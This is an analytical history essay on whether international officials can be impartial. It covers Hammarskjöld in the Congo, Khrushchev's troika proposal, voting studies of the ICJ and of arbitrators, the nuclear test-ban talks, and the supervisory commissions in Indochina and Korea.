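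Maria Stella Rognoni, a historian who has used Dag Hammarskjöld's coded cables in Stockholm, argues that the contest between the superpowers was just one of several constraints on him, along with the rivalries among Congolese politicians.

### The Americans around him

Bunche, Cordier and Wieschhoff were all American citizens, Wieschhoff by naturalisation. Arkadev, the Soviet official who headed the political department, had no comparable part in running the operation.

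This does not mean the three took orders from Washington. Around the start of September, Bunche told the press that UN troops would not intervene if Lumumba's and Tshombe's forces began to fight seriously. Herter, who wanted the UN to keep Lumumba's soldiers out of Katanga, complained that Bunche might have read the mandate too narrowly. Bunche, an American, had followed Hammarskjöld's rule on that point against his own government's wishes.

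The more likely problem was that Cordier and his UN colleagues agreed with one another too easily. Cordier was shocked at how little Ileo understood of Soviet maneuvering in the Congo, and gave him what Hammarskjöld's American visitors called a professor's lesson. A Ghanaian or Egyptian official might have asked how closing the airports would look to Lumumba. The United Arab Republic saw the problem at once. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive record, Nasser told Khrushchev that his government had threatened to withdraw its troops if the UN used them to seize the Leopoldville airfield and radio station.

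### October: the rule works for Lumumba

After Mobutu's coup, Lumumba stayed in the prime minister's residence under UN guard. On 15 October American diplomats asked Hammarskjöld to have him moved out, because the house was a symbol of office, but Hammarskjöld refused. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* (1960) reports him saying that he still regarded Lumumba as prime minister. He continued to think Kasavubu's order had been legal, but Ileo had never gone before Parliament, and the only parliamentary vote since then had favoured Lumumba. He also called the warrant for Lumumba's arrest clearly improper, since members of parliament had immunity for political acts.

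The Americans then asked whether he could do something else to strengthen Lumumba's rivals. He replied that this was a perfectly valid objective for the United States but could not be one for the UN. He said the UN had to act on principles, which had earlier worked in Kasavubu's favour and were now working in Lumumba's.

This conversation is the best evidence in his defence. He was speaking privately to the government that was paying much of the bill, had nothing to gain by refusing it, and kept to a rule that now hurt the side he preferred. The change was visible in Leopoldville too. Time complained in *Squeezing the Colonel* that UN officials who had first condoned Mobutu's takeover were now undermining him.

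The American diplomats had a less flattering explanation. They still thought that Hammarskjöld "would be delighted to see Lumumba out of way", but believed that Soviet attacks and criticism from African and Asian governments had pushed him towards an accommodation. If they were right, Khrushchev's attacks on him had helped make the operation fairer. Hammarskjöld, who had spoken to the Assembly against drifting by compromise, would not have liked this account. The telegram doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

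### Lumumba's death

On 22 November the General Assembly voted 53 to 24, with 19 abstentions, to seat Kasavubu's delegation as the Congo's representatives. Five days later Lumumba slipped out of the residence and set off for Stanleyville by road. Mobutu's soldiers caught him in Kasai in early December. The UN command had told its troops not to interfere with either Lumumba or his pursuers. On 17 January 1961 the authorities in Leopoldville had him flown to Katanga with two colleagues, and Katangan soldiers shot all three that night in the presence of Belgian officers.

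The UN command already distinguished between protecting Lumumba at his house and protecting him on the road. When Ghanaian soldiers escorted him around Leopoldville in October, Hammarskjöld told the Americans that this was an error and that the men had been reprimanded. UN troops guarded him at home because an attack there would have been a plain breach of order, whereas escorting him to Stanleyville would have helped him set up a rival government. The rule was consistent, but once he was a prisoner and soldiers were beating him, saving his life would not have meant choosing a prime minister. UN troops had fired few shots for either him or his enemies, and he died because they kept to that practice.

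Historians divide the blame for Lumumba's fall and murder in different ways. Ludo De Witte, a Belgian sociologist whose 1999 book on the murder led to a parliamentary inquiry in Brussels, accuses the UN's leaders of complicity in Lumumba's fall. Urquhart, who was on the UN staff in Leopoldville in the summer of 1960, rejected the charge. Emmanuel Gerard and Bruce Kuklick, in *Death in the Congo*, find that records from the time contradict the memoirs and authorised biographies in which Western and UN officials distanced themselves from the killing. According to Turner's review of their book, they compare the case to the Agatha Christie novel in which twelve suspects each stab the victim.

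The comparison to assassins fits Belgium, the Congolese leaders who sent Lumumba to Katanga, and the American Central Intelligence Agency, which had been trying to have him killed since August. It fits the UN less well. Cordier helped to bring Lumumba down by closing the airports and the radio station, but Dayal and the Ghanaian troops then kept him alive for weeks, against the wishes of most of those who wanted him removed.

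### The Assembly's vote of September 1960

Hammarskjöld's supporters could point to a General Assembly vote. The Soviet Union had vetoed a Security Council resolution asking him to carry on, so the Assembly met in emergency session. Early on 20 September it adopted a similar text, resolution 1474, by 70 votes to none with 11 abstentions. It asked him to continue "vigorous action" and appealed to the Congolese to settle their conflicts peacefully, with help from African and Asian representatives.

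Delegates could vote for this resolution without thinking the UN had been impartial. Ghana, Guinea, Indonesia, Morocco and the United Arab Republic, which were among its 17 African and Asian sponsors, had just criticised the UN's conduct before the Security Council. According to the United Nations yearbook, several speakers said UN officials had made mistakes, particularly by not working closely enough with the central government. They wanted the operation to continue because the likely alternative was a war in which each superpower armed its own side. Others defended Hammarskjöld's good faith but disagreed with how he had carried out the mandate.

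States also abstained for different reasons. The Soviet Union and its allies thought the UN was working against Lumumba, whereas France and South Africa objected that the resolution interfered in the Congo's internal affairs.

The Assembly voted separately on one paragraph, which asked all states not to send military aid to the Congo except at the Secretary-General's request. It passed by 80 votes to none with one abstention, so nearly all the states that abstained on the whole text, including most of the Soviet bloc, must have voted for it. Three days before Khrushchev proposed to abolish the office of Secretary-General, his allies had supported letting its holder decide when states should send military aid to the Congo. This suggests that they still thought he could be useful to them, or that they did not want to oppose the African sponsors in public.

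The vote is good evidence that most governments preferred Hammarskjöld's operation to the alternatives. We can infer little from it about his intentions, because the delegates relied on his reports and speeches, and the American notes of what he had said on the night of 5 September were secret.

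## Do international officials favour their own states?

The Congo telegrams describe one Secretary-General in one crisis, but Khrushchev's claim covered anyone who might hold such a post. To test it, researchers need comparable decisions by many officials. Judges are the easiest to study because their votes are public, their cases usually have two sides, and some judges come from one of the countries in the case.

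### Judges

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) used the court's votes since 1946 to compare how judges treated their own states and other states. Judges voted for their home states about 90 per cent of the time.

Even with a bias this large, more than half of the votes for the home state may be ones a fair judge would also have cast. Suppose a fair judge would side with the home state in half of such cases. Out of a hundred votes, fifty would then have gone to the home state anyway, bias would account for about forty, and the other ten went against the home state. The half is only an assumption. Large states nearly always have a judge on the bench and can afford good lawyers, so they may deserve to win more often. If they do, bias explains fewer of the votes.

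Judges have voted against their own states in some important cases. In 1952 the court decided that it had no power to hear Britain's complaint against Iran for nationalising the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The court's British president, Arnold McNair, voted against Britain, while the American judge, Green Hackworth, dissented in Britain's favour. The next year the court unanimously awarded Britain some islets in the English Channel that France also claimed, with the French judge, Jules Basdevant, voting for Britain.

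Judges also favoured states about as rich as their own and, on weaker evidence, states with a similar political system. But Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no sign that regional or military alignments affected votes. The result on alliances does not support Khrushchev's expectation that officials would follow their group of states. But he also counted Sweden, which had joined no alliance, as capitalist, and the result on wealth suggests that a judge from such a country would favour other rich countries even if no government asked.

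Later work has confirmed the home bias and reopened the question of whether judges vote in blocs. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined the court's cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favour their home state or the state that appointed them. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used split votes up to January 2023 to place each judge on a scale according to who voted with whom. He compared this with a similar scale for countries in the General Assembly and found that the judges divided along much the same lines as their home states.

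Dyevre's method leaves out unanimous votes, so it shows how judges divide when they disagree but exaggerates how divided the court is overall. It also cannot distinguish a judge who obeys a government from one who grew up in the same country as its diplomats and sincerely thinks as they do. The difference may hardly matter to a state that loses a case, but it is important when choosing a remedy, because a rule against taking instructions does nothing about sincere agreement.

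The best evidence that international officials show little bias towards their own states comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against governments. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), the political scientist Erik Voeten studied when its judges dissented and found no evidence that they systematically favoured their countries' friends or states with a similar culture. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments and other formerly socialist ones. Voeten took this to mean that they wanted to put right a particular kind of injustice. A judge with that motive has strong opinions, but they weigh against the judge's own side, which Khrushchev expected officials to favour.

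### Arbitrators

Studies of real cases are limited because nobody assigns judges or disputes at random. Puig and Strezhnev avoided this problem in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017) by running an experiment on arbitrators, the private judges whom companies and states hire to settle disputes. Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides.

Party-appointed arbitrators can favour the party that appointed them. The party may have picked someone who already agreed with it, or the appointment itself may bias the arbitrator, perhaps without the arbitrator noticing. To isolate the second effect, Puig and Strezhnev gave practising arbitrators a short description of an imaginary case and asked how the two sides should share the costs. They told some participants, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them. The others did not know who had appointed them.

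Among 266 participants, those who thought a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, an account by one of the researchers. This is probably the most awkward finding for Hammarskjöld, who relied on officials to know when they were free from such influences. The participants were professional arbitrators who were supposed to be independent, nobody had picked them for their sympathies, and the client was imaginary. Many of them would presumably have said they were free from influence.

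The experiment has limits. Arbitrators usually have a lot of freedom over costs, so the effect may be smaller where the law is clearer. Participants also answered alone, without two colleagues to argue with, so the experiment could not measure the effect on a whole panel's decision. And being appointed by a party is closer to the position of a senior UN official whose government nominated him than to simply sharing a state's nationality.

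Puig and Strezhnev's remedy is to keep arbitrators from knowing who appointed them. Florence Jaeger, a reader of the account, objected that arbitrators chosen for their known views would soon guess who had appointed them once the arguments began. The remedy cannot stop officials from favouring their own states, because they know their own nationality.

### Staff

Most international officials never vote, so researchers have to infer their preferences from other evidence. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, sends each borrower a team led by a "mission chief", who has the main responsibility for that country. IMF loans come with policy conditions, such as cutting a deficit or selling a state company. In *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, Lang (2024) matched 835 mission chiefs to more than 15,000 such conditions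 set between 1980 and 2016.

The same IMF chief usually handles several countries over a career, so a researcher can separate the chief's habits from the borrower's troubles. Lang found that the chiefs' ideological leanings affected the loan conditions they set. Because the study is about ideology rather than nationality, it is more relevant to the argument of 1960, when Khrushchev said that honest people from different systems would follow different consciences. But chiefs are not assigned at random, and no chief sets the conditions alone, because the IMF's board of member states has to approve the loans.

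Nationality does affect who gets hired. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country with a citizen as head or deputy head could expect its professional staff at that agency to grow by about an extra 4 per cent the next year. A country with 100 professional staff there would gain about four extra, or about twenty if the citizen stayed for five years. The effect did not extend to support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally. Home governments also tended to give the agency more money once their citizen was in charge, which is one likely reason for the extra jobs. After 2010 the advantage faded for rich countries but grew for developing ones.

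Such figures concern jobs, and a Brazilian official who hires Brazilians may still treat every country alike in the agency's work. But if an agency fills up with people from one country, they may come to work from that country's assumptions, as Cordier and his American colleagues seem to have done in the Congo.

Russia now complains about staffing as the Soviet Union did, and there is some evidence for its complaint. None of those 25 agencies had a Russian chief at any point in the period, though a Russian ran the UN's drugs and crime office for most of the 2010s. Over the UN's first sixty years, the countries with the largest number of senior posts for their size were small, rich democracies, above all the Nordic ones. Norway and Sweden supplied the first two Secretaries-General. A country's spending on diplomacy predicted its share of the top posts better than its wealth or its army did.

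### Washington and its citizens

The studies measure what officials do but seldom why. One possible reason they favour their own states is that their governments put pressure on them. In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee began looking for communists among the Americans on the UN's staff. Some refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Trygve Lie, then Secretary-General, asked three lawyers for advice and dismissed the staff who had refused. He also let the FBI work inside UN headquarters. Abraham Feller, the UN's chief lawyer and an American who had tried to protect the staff, killed himself that November.

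President Truman made the screening permanent in January 1953 by ordering federal agencies to investigate every American at the UN and send their findings to the Secretary-General. The order stayed in use until an American court ruled against it in 1986. Even Bunche, whom Khrushchev's side later treated as serving Washington's interests, had to appear before a loyalty board, which cleared him in 1954.

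Hammarskjöld told the FBI to leave the building, but he did not undo everything Lie had done. The UN's own staff tribunal ruled that Lie had wrongly dismissed eleven of the Americans and ordered him to take four of them back. Hammarskjöld declined to reinstate the four, so all eleven got money. The United States then argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay. In 1954 the International Court advised by nine votes to three that it could not, and the American judge, Hackworth, was one of the three.

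The remaining Americans had learned that their own government could end their careers, though none of this proves that they slanted their work. The tribunal and the court gave them some protection, but it came too late for those who had lost their jobs.

### Soviet secondment

Hardly any Soviet citizens made a career at the UN, so their government did not need a grand jury to investigate them. Ministries in Moscow lent staff to the UN for a few years on fixed contracts and then called them home. The best-known account is *Breaking with Moscow* (1985), the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, who in 1973 took over the political department that Arkadev had once headed.

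Shevchenko, who was in charge of the UN's political department, had sworn the same oath as every other UN official. He writes that Gromyko told him to remember that he was a Soviet ambassador first. He also writes that he reported to the Soviet mission and followed its instructions. Soviet staff had to hand over their UN salaries and got back the smaller pay of a Soviet diplomat. By his account, many of them were intelligence officers. Shevchenko also secretly informed the CIA for some years before he defected in 1978.

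A defector writing for American readers had reasons to make his story exciting, and the journalist Edward Jay Epstein argued that some of the spying could not have happened as the defector described it. But the evidence for the secondment system does not depend on the defector's word. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official in the UN Secretariat, asked for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet service. His UN superiors thought well of him, but the Secretary-General would not extend his contract. The staff tribunal upheld that decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no ground to overturn the tribunal's judgment. A Soviet official who left his government's service to work only for the UN could therefore lose his UN job too.

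Khrushchev's belief that every official serves somebody fitted the officials he knew. But his own government had arranged for Soviet officials to behave that way, so their behaviour is weak evidence about other people. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet government began to allow its citizens to hold permanent UN contracts, which makes little sense if nobody can be independent.

### Article 100 since 2022

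Russia has revived the old accusation over Ukraine. When António Guterres criticised Russia's recognition of two breakaway Ukrainian regions in February 2022, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said the Secretary-General had yielded to Western pressure. In April 2023 Lavrov chaired the Security Council with Guterres beside him and complained that Westerners had long outnumbered others in the Secretariat and that its staff now behaved politically. He asked Guterres to hold them to the standard of Article 100.

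Guterres had defended himself in September 2022, the day before Russia annexed four Ukrainian regions, by saying that it was his duty to uphold the Charter and that the annexation would have no legal value. He could point to the rule against acquiring territory by force, which states had accepted long before the war. Two weeks later the Assembly took the same view by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

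To show a breach of Article 100, Russia would need some sign that a government told Guterres what to say, and a statement Russia dislikes isn't enough. Lavrov's point about the staff is better, but it concerns who works in the Secretariat and doesn't prove that any particular decision was biased.

A second dispute fits Article 100 more closely. In October 2022 Western governments wanted the Secretariat to examine drones that Russia had fired at Ukraine. They said the drones came from Iran, and that supplying them would have broken a Security Council resolution. Russia answered that the Secretariat had no mandate to investigate, and that doing so at the request of a few states would mean taking instructions from them. The UN's chief lawyer, Miguel de Serpa Soares, told the Council that the Secretary-General would keep preparing his reports as before unless it gave him other guidance. That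 December an American diplomat complained that the UN had still not investigated and was apparently yielding to Russian threats. The mandate was vague and the Council could not agree on what it meant. Each side took the Secretary-General's reading of it as proof that he was afraid of the other.

There is some private evidence on Guterres too. American intelligence documents that leaked in April 2023 described him as too willing to accommodate Russia in order to protect a deal that let Ukraine ship grain through the Black Sea. The Americans had apparently been monitoring his communications, and what they learned annoyed them. This evidence counts against the idea that he took orders from Washington, and is roughly the opposite of what the Congo telegrams contain about Hammarskjöld.

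### The selection of 2026

The governments choosing Guterres's successor vote in secret and give no reasons, so the contest gives only hints of how much they value impartiality. Rebeca Grynspan's two opponents among the permanent members are believed to be the United States and Russia, according to the Lowy Institute's *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question*. Two permanent members had already voted against her on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). If the belief about her opponents is right, she is unlikely to be either country's candidate, which might count in her favour by Hammarskjöld's standard but has not helped her in the contest.

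Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana came behind her in the tenth poll. Each had eight favourable votes, one short of the nine a candidate needs, according to the leaked count in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, had earlier received many votes against her after she described Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide. She replied that if people judged diplomats on their countries' words, there would be no diplomats left.

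She has a point, since an ambassador speaks for a government and a Secretary-General must not. But the governments voting against her may not have cared about the difference. When five states with opposed views each hold a veto, a candidate who has said something definite about a war that one of them cares about is at a disadvantage, whether or not the statement was correct, and people who seem to have no opinions do better. This tests personal neutrality, or the appearance of it, but shows voters little about how a candidate would apply a rule to a friend.

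Rafael Grossi of Argentina, another front-runner, entered the race for UN Secretary-General while he was head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors report on Iran's nuclear programme and on a Ukrainian power station that Russian troops occupy. The Security Council's five permanent members have strong interests in both, and any of them can veto his candidacy. This is a problem even if he has not altered a word of the reports. Hammarskjöld raised the same problem about officials on loan to the UN, whose next job depends on someone else.

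The Lowy Institute article attributes the deadlock to the five permanent members having different ideas of what the job is for, and each having a veto. They can't pick the most impartial candidate if they disagree about what that person is supposed to do.

### Tenure and mixed panels

On average, judges and arbitrators favour the states and parties they are tied to, by enough to matter in close cases. No comparable study of Secretaries-General exists, and one would hardly be possible with only nine so far. The size of this bias depends on arrangements that governments can change.

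A panel of arbitrators can be impartial even when two of its three members are biased. If an arbitrator with no tie to either party would make the respondent pay half the time, the 20-point bias from the experiment means that the claimant's appointee would do so 70 per cent of the time and the respondent's appointee 30 per cent. If a chair with no tie joins them and the three vote independently, a majority will make the respondent pay exactly half the time. This result requires equal and opposite biases, majority voting, and a chair whom neither side controls. Real arbitrators also influence one another, so their votes are not independent.

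A judge on the International Court who always votes for their own state has one vote in about fifteen, which changes the result only when the other judges are almost evenly divided. The Secretary-General has no colleagues who can outvote him, so any bias he has directly affects the decision.

Job security matters as well. Voeten found some evidence that judges at the European Court of Human Rights favoured their own governments more when their careers were insecure. Until 2010 they served six-year terms that their governments could help to renew. A reform then gave them a single nine-year term, so they no longer needed their governments' support for another. Øyvind Stiansen compared votes before and after the reform and found that judges became more independent of the governments that had nominated them.

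A Secretary-General still serves a five-year term and can seek a second. The second requires the consent of the Security Council's permanent members, whose conduct he may have to criticise during the first. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Reformers have long proposed a single seven-year term, which would remove this reason to please the permanent members, though those members would still choose who gets the job.

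## Can an executive of three blocs act?

Better terms of appointment might make a single official less biased, but Khrushchev wanted three officials who would each openly take a side. His government described this proposal in most detail at the nuclear test-ban talks, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been holding in Geneva since October 1958. Commissions in Korea and Indochina had already tried balanced membership.

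### The test-ban organisation

The three governments were designing an organisation to detect secret nuclear tests. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes a Western plan for 160 to 170 control posts around the world, each with 61 staff and instruments for detecting explosions. The posts alone would need about 10,000 staff, while the whole UN Secretariat had little more than 4,000. If the instruments recorded a tremor that nobody could identify as natural, a team would search the site for signs of a bomb. An Administrator would run the system under a Control Commission of member states.

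The first Soviet drafts had no Administrator. In January 1959 Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, listed seven kinds of decision on which each of the three nuclear powers should have a veto, including any decision to send inspectors. Over the next year the negotiators shortened the list, mostly by settling disputed matters in advance. The Soviet Union offered to give up its veto on inspections if the West accepted an annual quota of them. A quota protects a distrustful state quite well, since a hostile Administrator could send inspectors to the wrong place only a fixed number of times a year. But the two sides never agreed on the number, with Moscow offering three a year and the West wanting twenty.

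By then the Soviet government had accepted a single Administrator, probably from an uncommitted country. In July 1960 it also agreed that he would have five deputies, one from an uncommitted country and two from each side. In *Nuclear Test*, the Australian prime minister, Menzies (1961), quoted Tsarapkin as saying that year that a neutral country could always supply "a really neutral person" for the job.

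The Western delegates doubted that people could put an international organisation ahead of their own country. At first they wanted no Soviet citizens on the technical staff of posts in the Soviet Union. They argued that if the instruments recorded something suspicious, Soviet staff would be torn between two loyalties, and nobody could count on them to choose the organisation. At one point the American Atomic Energy Commission held that no instrument operated by Soviet technicians was reliable. The Western argument was close to Khrushchev's about Hammarskjöld, although a Soviet technician had much more to fear from his government than Hammarskjöld had from Sweden's.

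### A council instead of an Administrator

The talks resumed on 21 March 1961 after a three-month break. Before the Western delegates could present their new proposals, Tsarapkin attacked the idea of a single executive, citing the Congo. He proposed replacing the Administrator with an Administrative Council of three, one member for each group of states in Khrushchev's plan for the UN. The members would "agree amongst themselves" on every step. When the Western delegates asked whether the members would vote, and whether a decision needed all of them, he said only that they would "act in agreement".

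Western governments took this to mean unanimity. McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote in April that the council could do nothing unless all three agreed, and that this nullified independent inspection. The State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* reproduces his memorandum. He was probably right about the voting, since the guarantee Khrushchev wanted required a veto.

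Suppose the instruments record a tremor in Siberia that might be a bomb. Under the Western plan, the Administrator would check whether it met criteria agreed beforehand, and if it did he would send a team. A government that stopped the team would be violating the treaty. Under the council, the Soviet member could prevent the team from being sent by withholding his agreement, and nobody would have broken any rule. The American member could do the same for a tremor in Nevada.

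The Western governments were less consistent about vetoes than this objection suggests. That spring they offered the Soviet Union a veto over the organisation's total annual budget, after arguing for more than a year that such a veto would let one country stop the whole system. Cutting off the money would have been a clumsy way to block an inspection, though, because everyone would have noticed and inspections in America would have stopped too. A government with a seat on the council could have blocked one inspection without stopping the others.

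The Soviet position had its own inconsistency. On 7 April Tsarapkin accepted a Western offer to enlarge the Control Commission, which supervised the executive, to eleven states, with four from each side and three uncommitted. The uncommitted states would decide any vote that split along bloc lines. Yet the Soviet government would not trust one neutral person to run the executive.

Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, had cabled Washington with five guesses at what the Soviets were doing, which he called purely speculative in *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*. The Soviets might want the Americans to walk out over an impossible condition and take the blame. They might be playing for time, or hoping to trade the council for fewer inspections. They might want an American refusal that would justify ending the talks and merging them with the negotiations on general disarmament. They might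 fear that a single Administrator would set a precedent for those negotiations. Or they might have no plan, and merely have "felt uncomfortable" at having accepted a single Administrator while attacking a single Secretary-General.

Stalling is the explanation that best fits what happened next. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. Jacobson and Stein conclude that preparations must have been under way when Tsarapkin spoke in March. But they also point out that he had been trying to restrict the Administrator from the start, and that the council went only slightly further than his earlier demands about deputies. The Soviet government could therefore have believed in the demand and still used it to stall.

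On 30 August, hours before the Soviet announcement, the Americans had offered two more safeguards. Under the first, any seven of the eleven states on the Commission could dismiss the Administrator, so the Soviet side could remove him if it persuaded all three uncommitted members. Under the second, uncommitted countries could supply half of each team inspecting a nuclear power's territory. Both were serious answers to the fear of a biased official, but the conference never discussed them.

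### Vienna

Khrushchev defended the council to Kennedy at Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. Two days later Kennedy described the talks to congressional leaders. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev had repeated that nobody was neutral and had called control a form of espionage. He would not accept serious inspection until the two sides had decided on complete disarmament, and he wanted to merge the two negotiations. Kennedy replied that fifteen years of talks about general disarmament had made no progress.

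Khrushchev also handed over a memorandum. According to a passage that Menzies quotes, no control can be free from intelligence work as long as states have armed forces. Jacobson and Stein read it as implying that Moscow would drop the troika for the test ban if the two sides settled general disarmament at the same time.

That offer is hard to reconcile with the theory that no man is neutral, since scrapping the missiles wouldn't make anybody neutral. It makes more sense if Khrushchev was worried mainly about what inspectors would see. The Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles in 1961 than his boasts implied, and secrecy hid this. Once the missiles were gone, an unfriendly inspector could do little harm. But an unfriendly general could still be dangerous, and the same memorandum insisted that the three groups of states share command of any international force in a disarmed world.

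Kennedy told the congressional leaders that the main question was now how to break off the talks so that the Soviets "would seem to be responsible". Dean had suspected the Soviets of planning to do the same to the United States. On 8 June the State Department telegraphed American embassies that the "three-headed monster" raised doubts about whether reliable control was feasible, for a test ban or for disarmament.

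### Unanimity and majority voting

How often a council of three could act depends on its voting rule. Suppose each member independently approves a contested measure with probability 0.8. Under a unanimity rule, the measure passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Under majority rule, it also passes when exactly one member objects, which happens with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 38 per cent, bringing the total to about 90 per cent.

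The gap widens when an operation needs several decisions in a row, as the Congo operation did. The chance that five such measures all pass is about 58 per cent under majority rule and less than 4 per cent under unanimity.

Members from rival blocs do not decide independently, however, because a measure that pleases one often annoys the other for the same reason. If each member still approves a measure with probability 0.8, but the Western and socialist members never object to the same measure and the neutral member decides independently, unanimity passes 48 per cent of measures and majority rule 92 per cent. These averages are close to the earlier ones, but the blocs now disagree on two-fifths of the measures. Unanimity passes none of these, and under majority rule the neutral member decides every one.

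On the questions that divide the blocs, a council with majority voting works much like a single neutral Administrator with two partisan colleagues. The colleagues could read the files, argue with him, warn their governments, and together overrule him if he offended both. But when they disagreed, his vote would decide, and each bloc would have to ask the same questions about his impartiality that Khrushchev had asked about Hammarskjöld's. Someone who believes that there are no neutral men has to insist on unanimity and accept that the council will do nothing whenever the blocs disagree.

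### India's vote in Indochina

The Geneva conference of 1954, which ended France's war in Indochina, set up three-country commissions to supervise the peace in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. According to Clemson University, communist Poland, anti-communist Canada and neutral India each supplied a third of the staff, and India also supplied the chairman. In 1961 Time called the commission in Laos exactly the kind of directorate that Khrushchev wanted to inflict on the UN.

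The commissions differed greatly from the proposed troika in two ways. They investigated and reported but commanded no army, and the Vietnam commission could take most decisions by majority. It needed unanimity for the most serious questions, such as one side's troops entering the other's zone in a way that might restart the war.

The Vietnam commission did its best work at the beginning, when both armies wanted to separate. They withdrew to their own halves of the country within the roughly ten months the agreement allowed. Civilians could also choose a side, and the authorities expected several tens of thousands to move. According to Słowiak's *Population Exchange Between Vietnamese States During Years 1954–1955*, hundreds of thousands went south, and supervising their movement was one of the commission's most important tasks.

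Once the two Vietnams were fighting again, the members split, and they issued two reports that a unanimity rule would have stopped. In June 1962 India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was sending men and weapons to the rebels in the South, and that South Vietnam was taking in more American military help than the agreement allowed. Poland dissented, and India wrote a rebuttal. In February 1965, after American aircraft had begun bombing the North, India and Poland reported on the bombing and Canada dissented.

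India's changes of partner are mild evidence that it was judging each case on its merits, but North Vietnam disagreed. Late in 1963 one of its officials, Ha Van Lau, complained to Chodorek, a Polish diplomat in Hanoi, that the commission was acting on American orders through its Indian delegate. Lau was speaking to a friendly government. According to Chodorek's report to Warsaw (1963), North Vietnam planned to mention only the commission's organisational and financial difficulties to Britain and the Soviet Union, the co-chairmen of the Geneva conference.

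Lau had some grounds for suspicion, since India had by then fought a border war with China, North Vietnam's ally. But the finding that offended Hanoi, that the North was sending men and weapons south, was true. India's quarrel with China may have made it readier to report this.

Neither Vietnam let the commission see very much. The commission could outvote Poland, but it couldn't force the authorities on either side to allow inspections. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1962 report says that the Americans published it with two letters from that April, one to Saigon and one to Hanoi, protesting that the authorities were not co-operating with attempts to inspect for war material.

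In Laos the majority itself sometimes prevented inspection. Canada wanted mobile teams to make surprise visits, but the Indian and Polish members obstructed the idea, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*. All three Laotian factions also hindered the inspectors. When the commission recorded North Vietnamese violations, the communist faction, the Pathet Lao, tightened its restrictions on where inspectors could travel.

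The Soviet Union tried to change the voting rule of the commission in Laos at a second Geneva conference, in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet delegate, Georgy Pushkin, told the American Averell Harriman that a troika meant "three beautiful horses moving smoothly in stride", according to Time. Under the compromise the conference reached, the commission could start and carry out an investigation by majority vote, but its conclusions on major questions and all its recommendations had to be unanimous. Poland alone could no longer stop an inquiry, though it could stop the commission from recommending anything afterwards. North Vietnam kept more than 7,000 troops in Laos in violation of the new agreement.

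The 1973 Paris agreement on Vietnam went further towards the Soviet model and left out the neutral chairman. The new commission had Hungary and Poland on one side and Canada and Indonesia on the other, and it could act only if all four agreed. Canada withdrew within months, and Iran took its place.

### Two commissions in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 allows a closer comparison, because it created two commissions with almost the same members. Both included Sweden and Switzerland, picked by the American-led UN Command, and Poland and Czechoslovakia, picked by the North Korean and Chinese commanders. The armistice called these four countries neutral nations, meaning only that their troops had not fought in Korea.

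The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had only four members and nobody to break a tie. It was supposed to check that neither side brought in extra troops or new kinds of weapons. Its teams watched five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and it could send mobile teams to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Each team drew half its officers from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Swedes and Swiss complained that they could not inspect properly in the North, where their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues sided with the hosts. When the members disagreed about whether to investigate, they split two against two and no investigation took place.

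The commission did keep records of the troops and equipment that passed through the ports, which neither side would have let the other do. But in 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South, and the teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone. The next year the Command announced that it would no longer observe the limits on new weapons. The deadlock had left each side free to rearm while accusing the other, and had not kept the balance between them.

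The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission had the same four members plus India as chairman, and decided by majority. It took charge of more than 22,000 prisoners who had refused to go home, and whose fate had held up the armistice for over a year. India sided with Poland and Czechoslovakia in an interim report on intimidation by prisoners' organisations in the camps. In January 1954 the Indian general, K. S. Thimayya, handed the remaining prisoners back to the armies that had captured them, and the communist side protested. Both sides were angry with India by the end, but the commission had finished its work.

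The repatriation commission did better partly because it had a single job with a deadline, which is easier than open-ended inspection. But it also had a fifth member, India, which gave it a way to get past a disagreement between its two halves. The supervisory commission had no way to do this.

### When a bloc would rather have no action

Khrushchev could have accepted nearly all of this and still wanted the veto. A state that expects the others to use the executive against it may prefer an executive that can't agree and so does nothing. According to a press report of the Soviet memorandum, Papers Past's *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, the three-man council was meant to "exclude the possibility that any one side could gain an advantage".

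Whether a state is right to prefer inaction depends on how much it could lose. If it gains 1 from each fair action by the executive and loses 9 from each hostile one, it is better off with no action at all when more than one action in ten is hostile. The Soviet government had reasons to put both the risk and the loss quite high. It usually lost votes in the UN, and an inspector in the wrong place might learn where its few missiles were.

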